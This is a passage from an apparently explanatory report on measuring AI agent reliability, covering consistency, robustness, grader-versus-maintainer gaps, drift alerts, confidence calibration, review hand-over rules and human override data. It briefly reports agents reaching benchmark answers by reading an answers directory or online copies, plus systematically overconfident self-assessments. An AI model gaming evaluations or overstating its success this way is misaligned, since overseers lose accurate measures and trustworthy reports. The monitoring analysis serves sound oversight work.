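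Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. Using so few runs makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0, because its five results would sometimes agree by chance.

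Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs, first by how often each type occurs and then by their order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy first in the next. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so the score for frequency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Resource consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities. The overall consistency score is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores.

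Robustness is a ratio of success rates:

robustness = success under the changed condition ÷ success under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1

Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, shows outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over both benchmarks. The researchers' post, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, gives a lower range of 30% to 75%, based on an earlier formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero. The team has since corrected the formula.

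The measures improved unevenly between two OpenAI models released less than five months apart. The scores below come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2*, *GPT-5.5* and *Benchmark* pages.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
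| Robustness to altered environment | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, success nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. A question with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, so GPT-5.5's average consistency of 0.60 means it had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Its cost and effort also varied, with a resource consistency of 0.61, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean.

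Most models coped well with faults and altered formats, but the fault test included errors on so few calls that it could hardly have distinguished between them. Rewording requests caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does limited damage in τ-bench, where few sequences of actions are valid, whereas in GAIA it can lead the agent to an entirely different web search. The refund agent's work resembles τ-bench, but that is only partly reassuring. If rewording reduced its success rate by the same proportion as it did GPT-5.2's on τ-bench, the rate would fall from 95% to 83%, a much larger drop than the 3-point gap.

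These numbers are rough because τ-bench has only 26 tasks, which makes each task worth almost four percentage points, and the team tried only one harness per benchmark. An agent that fails consistently can also score high on consistency and robustness. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a success rate of 20.5%, but an outcome consistency of 0.76 and perfect robustness to rewording. Consistency and robustness are therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

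### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the refund shop tries two agents on five requests and runs each request five times.

| Request | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 5 of 5 correct | 4 of 5 correct |
| Late delivery | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Wrong size | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Duplicate charge | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gift return | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
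| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Agent A can't handle gift returns. The shop can send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent, and an engineer fixing the fault can reproduce it every time. With Agent B, the shop can't tell which requests to send to staff. Two customers with the same claim may get different answers, and if the agent's runs are independent, its chance of getting any one request right five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

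The shop could raise agent B's success rate to about 90% by asking it for three decisions on each request and acting on the majority. This wouldn't help agent A, because the majority would be wrong on every gift return. The average success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether majority voting would help.

The daily audit also doesn't show whether the agent would repeat a failure, because each of the 400 audited requests went through it only once. To find out, the shop has to replay some requests in a test environment where no money moves. Replaying the day's 32 or so audited failures five times each would separate the repeatable faults from the erratic ones, and it would take little work because the auditors have already established the right answers.

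Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency and success are equivalent for a perfect agent, but think this has little bearing on current agents. At 92% success, the two measures can still differ a good deal. The refund agent would score about 0.76 for consistency over five runs if it had a 92% chance of success on every request, but 1 if it always failed the same 8%.

### When the tests pass and people refuse

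The pre-launch figure may also be too high because the tests pass work that a person would reject. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this for code. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent proposes a code change, known as a pull request, and an automated grader runs tests on it.

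METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the automated grader. The pull requests covered 95 of the problems and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

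They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that human judgement is an imperfect standard. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the agents' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below it before the correction. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

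Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, but they also found code that broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, accepting any change the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were again about half those from the automated grader, which suggests that fussiness over final details is not the main cause of the gap.

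The experiment has several limits. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after feedback. Maintainers worked without their normal automated checks and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR also found that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it included only the best model at each date, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The size of the gap is much better established than its trend, and the estimate applies to models released before October 2025. An earlier METR comparison used 18 harder tasks, one model and METR staff as reviewers, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

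Automated tests can also reject valid solutions. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change. If that happened often in METR's sample, the real gap would be smaller. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. Correcting for that rate made little difference, though 27 problems are too few to rule out a rate several times as high.

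The raw merge rate in ordinary use is weaker evidence of code quality than METR's blinded reviews, because pull requests often fail for reasons that don't show the code was wrong. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,000 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that requests commonly failed because reviewers abandoned them or because they duplicated existing work.

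The code results can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in refunds, where there is less room for disagreement over style. But they show that the shop needs to use one standard for both success rates. If a program marked the pre-launch tests and auditors mark production, some of the 3-point gap may come from the change of marker. The shop can check by mixing a few hundred old test results, unlabelled, into the production cases its auditors mark. If the auditors accepted 94% of those test results and the program had accepted 95%, one of the three points would come from the change of marker.

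### Splitting the gap into mix and performance

Suppose the same auditors marked both sets, so the three-point gap is real. When the shop sorts its requests into simple and complex, it finds two causes for the gap, although a rise in one difficult kind of request could have explained all of it.

| | Share of tests | Success in tests | Share of production | Success in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
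| Simple requests | 80% | 97% | 60% | 96% |
| Complex requests | 20% | 87% | 40% | 86% |
| All requests | 100% | 95% | 100% | 92% |

To separate the causes, the shop calculates what the overall success rate would be if the agent were as good as in the tests but faced the production mix:

0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 87% = 93%

The change in the mix of requests accounts for two points of the drop, from 95% to 93%. The remaining point, from 93% to 92%, comes from lower success within each type of request. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age.

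In general, with a sum over all types of request:

gap = Σ (test share − production share) × test success + Σ production share × (test success − production success)

The first sum is the mix effect. The second is the mix-adjusted gap, which for the refund agent is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 1 = 1 point.

The split sometimes depends on the choice of weights. Suppose the agent had stayed at 97% on simple requests and fallen to 84.5% on complex ones. Overall success would still be 92%, and performance would still account for one point under the formula. But with the test shares as weights, performance would account for 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.5 points and the mix for 2.5. Production shares are better for monitoring because they reflect the requests customers now send.

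The categories matter more than the weights. If complex requests now include more gift returns than before, the formula will count the resulting fall in the success rate as worse performance, because it adjusts only for changes in the mix between categories, not within them. The shop should also sort requests by what the customer asked, not by what the agent did. If "complex" meant any request that took more than ten tool calls, simple requests would be classed as complex whenever the agent got worse at them and needed more than ten calls, and part of its decline would look like a change in mix.

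Engineers in older fields call the distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that a general AI agent has a fixed profile, since it may encounter websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A refund agent's work is narrow enough to sort into perhaps a dozen types, but even its profile can change from month to month.

The remaining one-point fall could have many causes, and the Princeton experiments suggest some to test first. The shop can rewrite its test cases in its customers' language and run them again. If success on simple cases falls from 97% to 96%, wording alone is enough to explain the fall. The shop can test timeouts and the production database's formats the same way. Measuring a one-point difference takes several thousand runs, because 400 runs of each version would have a standard error of more than a point.

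### An alert on growth

A threshold on the raw gap could be crossed because the mix of requests changed, even if the agent did not get worse. If complex requests rise from 40% to 60% of production while the agent stays equally good at each type, overall success falls to 90% and the raw gap grows from three points to five, but the mix-adjusted gap stays at one point. The shop may want to send more of the complex requests to staff because there are 400 more failures a day, but the agent has no new fault to find.

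The raw gap can also hide a fault. If simple requests return to 80% of production while success on both types drops by two points, to 94% and 84%, the overall rate is

0.80 × 94% + 0.20 × 84% = 92%

Nothing appears to have changed. The mix-adjusted gap, however, has grown from one point to three.

The shop should therefore record the mix-adjusted gap over the first month after launch and raise an alert when it has grown by more than chance would explain. The limit comes from the same formula as the limits on the success rate. With 240 simple and 160 complex requests in a daily audit, the standard error of the mix-adjusted gap is

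√(0.60² × 0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 240 + 0.40² × 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 160) = 0.0133

or 1.33 points. The launch value, from thirty days of audits, has a standard error of 0.24 points. The two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Period of audits | Standard error of the growth | Alert when the mix-adjusted gap exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.36 points | 5.1 points |
| One week | 0.56 points | 2.7 points |
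| Thirty days | 0.34 points | 2.0 points |

A gap of three points would usually exceed the weekly limit but rarely the daily one. To catch slower growth in the gap, the shop can add up the daily values in a CUSUM chart. The adjustment barely reduces sensitivity, since the standard error for one day is almost the same as for the unadjusted success rate.

Because the rule responds only to growth, it misses a gap that was too large from the start. An agent that launched with a mix-adjusted gap of eight points would never trigger an alert if the gap stayed at eight. Somebody has to check once whether the launch gap is acceptable.

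### Tests that go out of date

An obvious objection is that the tests describe the shop as it was before launch. Policies change and new products bring new kinds of claim, so after a year the 95% may mean very little. If so, a gap measured from it seems a poor basis for an alert.

For the most part, the rule escapes this objection. Its alert depends on the difference between today's gap and the launch gap. With today's mix as weights for both:

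growth = Σ share today × (test success − success today) − Σ share today × (test success − success at launch)

= Σ share today × (success at launch − success today)

The test results cancel out as long as the shop keeps the original figures, so their age can neither cause an alert nor prevent one. The comparison is between production now and production at launch, type by type. The tests are still needed before launch, when there is no production record, and for deciding whether the launch gap is acceptable.

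New kinds of request are a harder problem. Suppose the shop starts to sell subscriptions, and refunds on them soon make up 10% of all requests. The agent gets 70% of them right. If the shop counts them as complex, and the agent gets 86% of other complex requests right, which make up 30% of the total, success on complex requests falls to 82%. The mix-adjusted gap grows from 1 point to 2.6, enough to breach the thirty-day limit, although the agent handles the older kinds of request as well as before. The alert is still useful because the agent is bad at subscription refunds, but reverting to an older version wouldn't help. The shop should make these refunds a separate type, write tests for them and record a new launch value.

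Another difficulty is that the answers in old tests can go out of date. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time to catch agents that get worse unnoticed. But if the shop has extended its refund period from 30 days to 60, scoring against the old answers will count some correct decisions as wrong. If the agent scores 93% on the rerun, the raw gap appears to shrink from three points to one, even though production hasn't improved.

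Test scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. The Princeton HAL team found that agents in its GAIA set-up had access to a directory containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to online copies of the benchmark. The team closed these loopholes for the final results. In December 2025, it withdrew one agent's results from Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard page because the agent's file of demonstrations contained examples from the test. Improvements to the test software can also change scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that the models Epoch re-evaluated scored significantly higher after a February 2026 upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits.

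The shop therefore needs to store the version of its tests and harness with every result. When it revises either, it should run the live agent on both versions on the same day. If the agent scores 95% on the old tests and 93% on the new ones, the two-point difference comes from the change in tests, and the shop can subtract it before comparing the next release with the live agent.

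## Controlled experiments on whether agents know when they will fail

The refund agent gets 8% of requests wrong, and the shop wants its staff to review those requests rather than the ones it handles correctly. To do that, the shop needs to know, before paying any refund, which decisions are likely to be wrong. The easiest indicator to get is the agent's own confidence, which the shop asks it to rate from 0 to 100 after it reaches a decision. Researchers have tested how far these ratings can be trusted, and the results depend partly on which measure they use.

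### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error sorts tasks into bands by stated confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration error = Σ (tasks in band ÷ all tasks) × |mean stated confidence − observed success|

Suppose the shop has 1,000 audited tasks, or two and a half days of audits.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Correct | Observed success | Distance | Share × distance |
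|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 665 | 95% | 4 points | 0.028 |
| 95% | 200 | 176 | 88% | 7 points | 0.014 |
| 85% | 100 | 79 | 79% | 6 points | 0.006 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | | 0.048 |

The calibration error is 0.048. This equals the difference between the agent's mean confidence, 96.8%, and its success rate, 92%, because the agent is overconfident in every band.

The refund agent has a Brier score of 0.073, which is the average squared distance between its confidence and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A correct decision at 99% confidence has a squared distance of 0.0001, and a wrong one has 0.98. If an agent states confidence c on tasks with a true success rate of p, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c equals p, so an agent can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence.

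Discrimination, also called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The refund agent's 920 successes and 80 failures form 73,600 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 33,621 of them and the two tie in 29,158, which gives a score of 0.65. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which are common because agents tend to repeat the same few confidence values. Used as printed, it would give the refund agent 0.46.

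An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. All three agents below succeed on 92% of tasks.

| Agent | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.65 |
| States 92% every time | 0 | 0.074 | 0.50 |
| States 60% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.408 | 0.167 | 1.00 |

The agent in the last row has by far the worst calibration error and Brier score, but it would be the most useful to the shop, because the shop could send every decision marked 50% to staff and catch every failure.

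Confidence can refer to a single step or to the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines calibration separately for each, because good calibration on steps doesn't guarantee good calibration on the task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and errors are independent, it gets the whole task right about 90% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the confidences from a run's steps into one number by taking the last, the average or the lowest. The shop avoids the problem by asking for a single confidence in the whole refund decision.

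### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues collected confidence ratings in the same experiments that measured consistency and robustness. After each task, a program prompted the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100, with the whole conversation still in its context. They chose self-rating because companies that use commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities.

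The scores below are for the same 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They come from the Princeton dashboard's page *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, *GPT-5.2*, *Claude 3.5 Haiku* and *Claude 3 Haiku*. The dashboard subtracts calibration error and Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. The table undoes this, so lower is better for both. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicted the model's average success rate.

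| Model | Success | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning (earlier edition) | 67.7% | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (earlier edition) | 42.3% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

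Newer models are much better calibrated, but even GPT-5.5 scores about the same as the constant forecast. Its discrimination of 0.72 is encouraging, but it is based on the equivalent of five failed tasks, given 26 tasks and a 20% failure rate.

Across both benchmarks, Princeton HAL's dashboard shows calibration errors from 0.07 to 0.64 for the 15 agents, while discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, ties for the lowest discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models were the best calibrated. On GAIA, the web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 stood out, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently understated its chances of success. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The researchers suggest that the simulated customer's replies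 in τ-bench give the agent a clue to whether it has succeeded, while web searches do not.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from grading errors. GPT-5.2 with extra-high reasoning had a calibration error of 0.19 on the 26 airline tasks without known errors. On the full set, which includes the 24 tasks with errors, its calibration error was 0.32, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. If the refund shop's auditors wrongly failed 2% of correct decisions, its agent's calibration error would likewise appear to rise, from 0.048 to 0.066.

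### Before, during and after a task

A rating given after the task comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already made. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made at different stages on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large code changes. A second agent, running on the same model as the one doing the task, made each forecast. Before the attempt it saw the task and the existing code, during the attempt it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. It could read files but not run tests. In one variant, it was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

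| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished work didn't help the forecasters tell successes from failures. Discrimination fell for all three models, from between 0.53 and 0.64 before the attempt to between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, though the drops are within sampling error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the forecaster. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failed one-line fix an 85% chance of success because it resembled the surrounding code. The reviewer that was looking for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would drop the new field.

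Telling the models to look for bugs cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per task. But GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction lowered its confidence overall without better separating the two. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced GPT's error to 0.01 without any new prompt. That low error is probably weak evidence of usefulness, since a curve fitted to forecasts that barely separate successes from failures will put almost every task near the 35% average. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failures than on successes, which would be an improvement, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm it.

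The models' predictions were usually wrong even when all three agreed. Before the attempt, they predicted the same outcome (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Results differ on how confidence changes during a task. Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters lost confidence as the run went on. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was similar on successes and failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked the working agent after every tool call how likely it was to succeed in the end. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, confidence distinguished successes from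 failures significantly better at the end than at the first step. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also measured confidence differently. One had a separate agent inspect the run for signs of confusion, and the other asked the agent doing the work. A team that changes which agent it asks, or how it asks, could therefore see reported confidence change even though the agent doing the work has not. It should version the confidence question along with the rest of the prompt.

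Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step and used the Brier score to reward confidence that matched the final outcome. In a simulated household environment, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. The agent learned to predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, a distinction operators need when deciding whether to interrupt a run.

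Hathidara also found that step-by-step confidence scores can look more informative than they are. On recorded runs in three environments, training raised discrimination to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, because late steps come disproportionately from long runs, which fail more often. After Hathidara controlled for both, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so it carried some information beyond step number and output length. Tests of confidence over whole runs should include step number alone as a baseline.

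### When to hand a task to a person

Let p be the true chance that the agent's decision is right, L the cost of a failure and R the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If a person reviews the decision first, and the review always prevents the failure, the cost is R. The shop should therefore hand the task over when

(1 − p) × L > R, or equivalently p < 1 − R/L

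If a review costs $4 and a wrong refund costs $50, the shop should review any decision with less than a 92% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Observed success | Expected loss by stated confidence | Actual expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | $0.50 | $2.50 | Agent acts |
| 95% | 88% | $2.50 | $6.00 | Person reviews |
| 85% | 79% | $7.50 | $10.50 | Person reviews |

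A shop that believed the stated numbers would let the agent act in the middle band, because the expected loss of $2.50 is less than the $4 cost of a review. Those decisions actually lose $6 each on average. Per 1,000 tasks, the shop would spend $400 on reviews and lose $2,950 to failures, for a total of $3,350. If it used the observed success rates instead, it would spend $1,200 and lose $1,750, for a total of $2,950. At 20,000 tasks a day, the overconfidence costs $8,000 a day. Reviewing everything or reviewing nothing would be worse, at $4,000 per 1,000 tasks in either case.

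The better rule needs 6,000 reviews a day, and the shop's staff do 2,000. When the number of reviews is fixed, which decisions get reviewed depends only on how they rank by confidence, not on calibration. The 2,000 decisions with the lowest confidence contain 420 failures, compared with 160 in a random 2,000. Staff would review the same 2,000 decisions if the agent had stated 60% confidence for them instead of 85%.

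Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch a share q, review is worthwhile only when (1 − p) × q × L > R. At q = 0.6, the shop should review only decisions with more than a 13% chance of failure and let the agent handle the middle band alone. The cost of a failure varies too. For an $800 refund, a $4 review pays for itself at a failure risk of 0.5%, so a person should check it even when the agent states a 99% chance of success.

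Scale Labs' *The Cost of Reliable AI* instead fixes a target success rate and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. The total cost is the cost of the model plus the share of cases reviewed times the cost of a review. This method suits a business with a contractual target, because the business doesn't have to put a price on failure.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models follow such a rule. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose tasks so that the model could do half of them. A contract was worth accepting if the chance of success was above 50%. Over 512 sequences, the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the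 fifth contract and made a profit, although it had barely improved at telling which tasks it could do. A shop will therefore probably gain more from correcting the agent's confidence than from explaining the hand-over rule to it.

### Setting a calibration threshold

Calibration error can't be negative, so chance variation in a band's success rate, up or down, raises the measured error. If the refund agent were perfectly calibrated, with its tasks still split 70:20:10, a daily audit of 400 tasks would show an error of about 0.018 on average. Splitting the same audit into ten equal bands would raise that to about 0.03, because each band would have only 40 tasks. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting an estimate of this bias, and finds that the correction helps most with many bands or few samples. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration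 of Classifiers* (2022) explains that the estimate comes from drawing new values around each band's success rate many times and measuring how much this noise adds to the error.

The choice of bands also changes the result. In a test on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that going from 5 to 50 fixed bands moved the calibration error by up to 0.02, which is large compared with the refund agent's 0.048. Bands that adapt to the data gave stable results, and the paper recommends them for dashboards. Bands that are too wide can hide errors. Suppose 700 tasks at 99% confidence succeed 97% of the time and 200 tasks at 91% confidence succeed 98% of the time. In a single band from 90% to 100%, the two errors cancel and the calibration error is zero. With a separate band for each group, it is 0.031. Since agents tend to state only a handful of confidence values, the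 simplest solution is one band for each common value.

No general figure for an acceptable calibration error would account for all this, so the shop should derive its threshold from its own audits with a bootstrap:

1. Collect thirty days of audits from a period when the agent was working properly.
2. Draw 400 of those tasks at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the calibration error with the same bands as on the dashboard.
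3. Repeat this 10,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 0.135% of the results exceed, the same false-alarm rate as the three-standard-error limit.

For the refund agent, this gives a threshold of about 0.09 for one day's audits. Drawing 2,800 tasks instead gives a threshold of about 0.064 for a week's audits. The sample size has to match the period, because a daily figure would exceed the weekly threshold about one day in eight even if nothing were wrong. If failures cluster on certain days, the program should draw whole days rather than single tasks.

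The 99% confidence band needs its own check because nobody reviews those decisions. Suppose success in that band falls from 95% to 93% while success in the 95% band rises from 88% to 95%. The calibration error stays at 0.048 and overall success at 92%, but the agent now makes 980 unreviewed mistakes a day instead of 700. A week's audit includes 1,960 tasks from the 99% band, so a limit three standard errors below 95% would be 93.5%, and the fall to 93% would usually set off an alert within a week.

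After recalibration, the shop reads a stated 99% as 95%, a stated 95% as 88% and a stated 85% as 79%. These conversions apply only to one version of the agent. If a new model stated 99% for everything and still got 92% right, a shop using the old conversions would treat every decision as 95% safe and send none to staff. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on shifting outcome rates, that a change in the overall success rate alone can invalidate such conversions. The shop should therefore build a new conversion table and a new baseline whenever the model changes. This takes longest for the sparse bands: at 40 audits a day, the 85% band needs about ten days before its standard error falls to two points. The shop could get a provisional table before launch by replaying old audited requests through the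 new model.

### Whether calibration error gives early warning

Calibration error has limited value as an early warning of falling success, because it needs the same audited outcomes as the success rate and so can't be calculated any sooner. For an agent that is overconfident in every confidence band, it also contains much the same information. If the agent's confidence stays the same and its success rate falls by two percentage points, calibration error rises by 0.02, and the daily figures for the two measures have nearly the same standard error.

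Calibration error can miss a decline in an agent's success rate. Suppose harder requests arrive, and the share of decisions at 85% confidence rises from 10% to 20% while the share at 99% falls from 70% to 60%. Overall success drops from 92% to 90.4%, but calibration error only rises from 0.048 to 0.050, because the agent is no more overconfident than before on any kind of decision.

In that case, the shop could spot the problem early from the agent's stated confidence, without an audit. Out of about 830 decisions an hour, the number at 85% confidence would rise from 83 to 166. That is an increase of more than nine standard errors, so the shop could see it within the hour. This works only if the agent states lower confidence when it is more likely to fail. It would not reveal a service that returns plausible but wrong customer data, and the weak discrimination in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment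 suggests that many other faults would also leave confidence high.

Calibration error can change while the success rate stays the same, for example after an update that makes a model state 99% confidence more often. That is worth an alert because it breaks the hand-over rule, but it doesn't predict that success will fall. The experiments here compare models or stages of a task, and none of them follows a deployed agent over time to see which figure changes first. Rabanser and colleagues list signals that predict failures as a subject for future research. Until an operator publishes both figures over time for a deployed agent, the shop has no good reason to treat calibration error as a leading indicator.

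## Field data on how often people override agents

Measuring the override rate, unlike calibration error, doesn't require audited outcomes. The shop's reviewers give 2,000 verdicts a day, five times as many as its auditors. It is less clear how much those verdicts reveal about the agent. Most public data on overrides come from coding agents, because their makers can log every approval and interruption.

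### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which customers run their own agents. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but can't link API requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 randomly chosen API tool calls individually. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so Claude classified it.

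A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission. Its use rose from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750.

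Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves each action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and the product's default settings at the time asked users to approve every action, which steered newcomers towards that style of supervision. Whatever the cause, experienced users' higher interruption rate can't simply mean a worse agent, since both groups used the same product.

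Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the agent improving, but Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded. Sessions may also have become shorter. If the average session had shrunk from 60 turns to 37, for example, staff would have intervened in 9% of turns in both months.

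The study lists the most common reasons for stopping, from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
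| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three rows) were unrelated to a mistake. Even the first row combines users who corrected an error with users who supplied a fact the agent could not have known.

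The agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can lower an override rate, because a person makes the hard decision before the agent has made one to reject. If a new version of the refund agent asked staff about every gift return, its override rate would probably fall even if its judgement had not improved. The shop should count these questions separately.

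Claude also estimated that only 0.8% of the API tool calls took an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. The figure is low partly because it counts calls rather than tasks. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent may read and edit files dozens of times in one task. If the refund agent made ten calls for each refund and only the last one paid the customer, 10% of its calls would move money, even though every refund would include such a call.

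### Three causes of the same fall

An override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. Let f be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and w the share of correct decisions that they override by mistake. Then

override rate = f × c + (1 − f) × w

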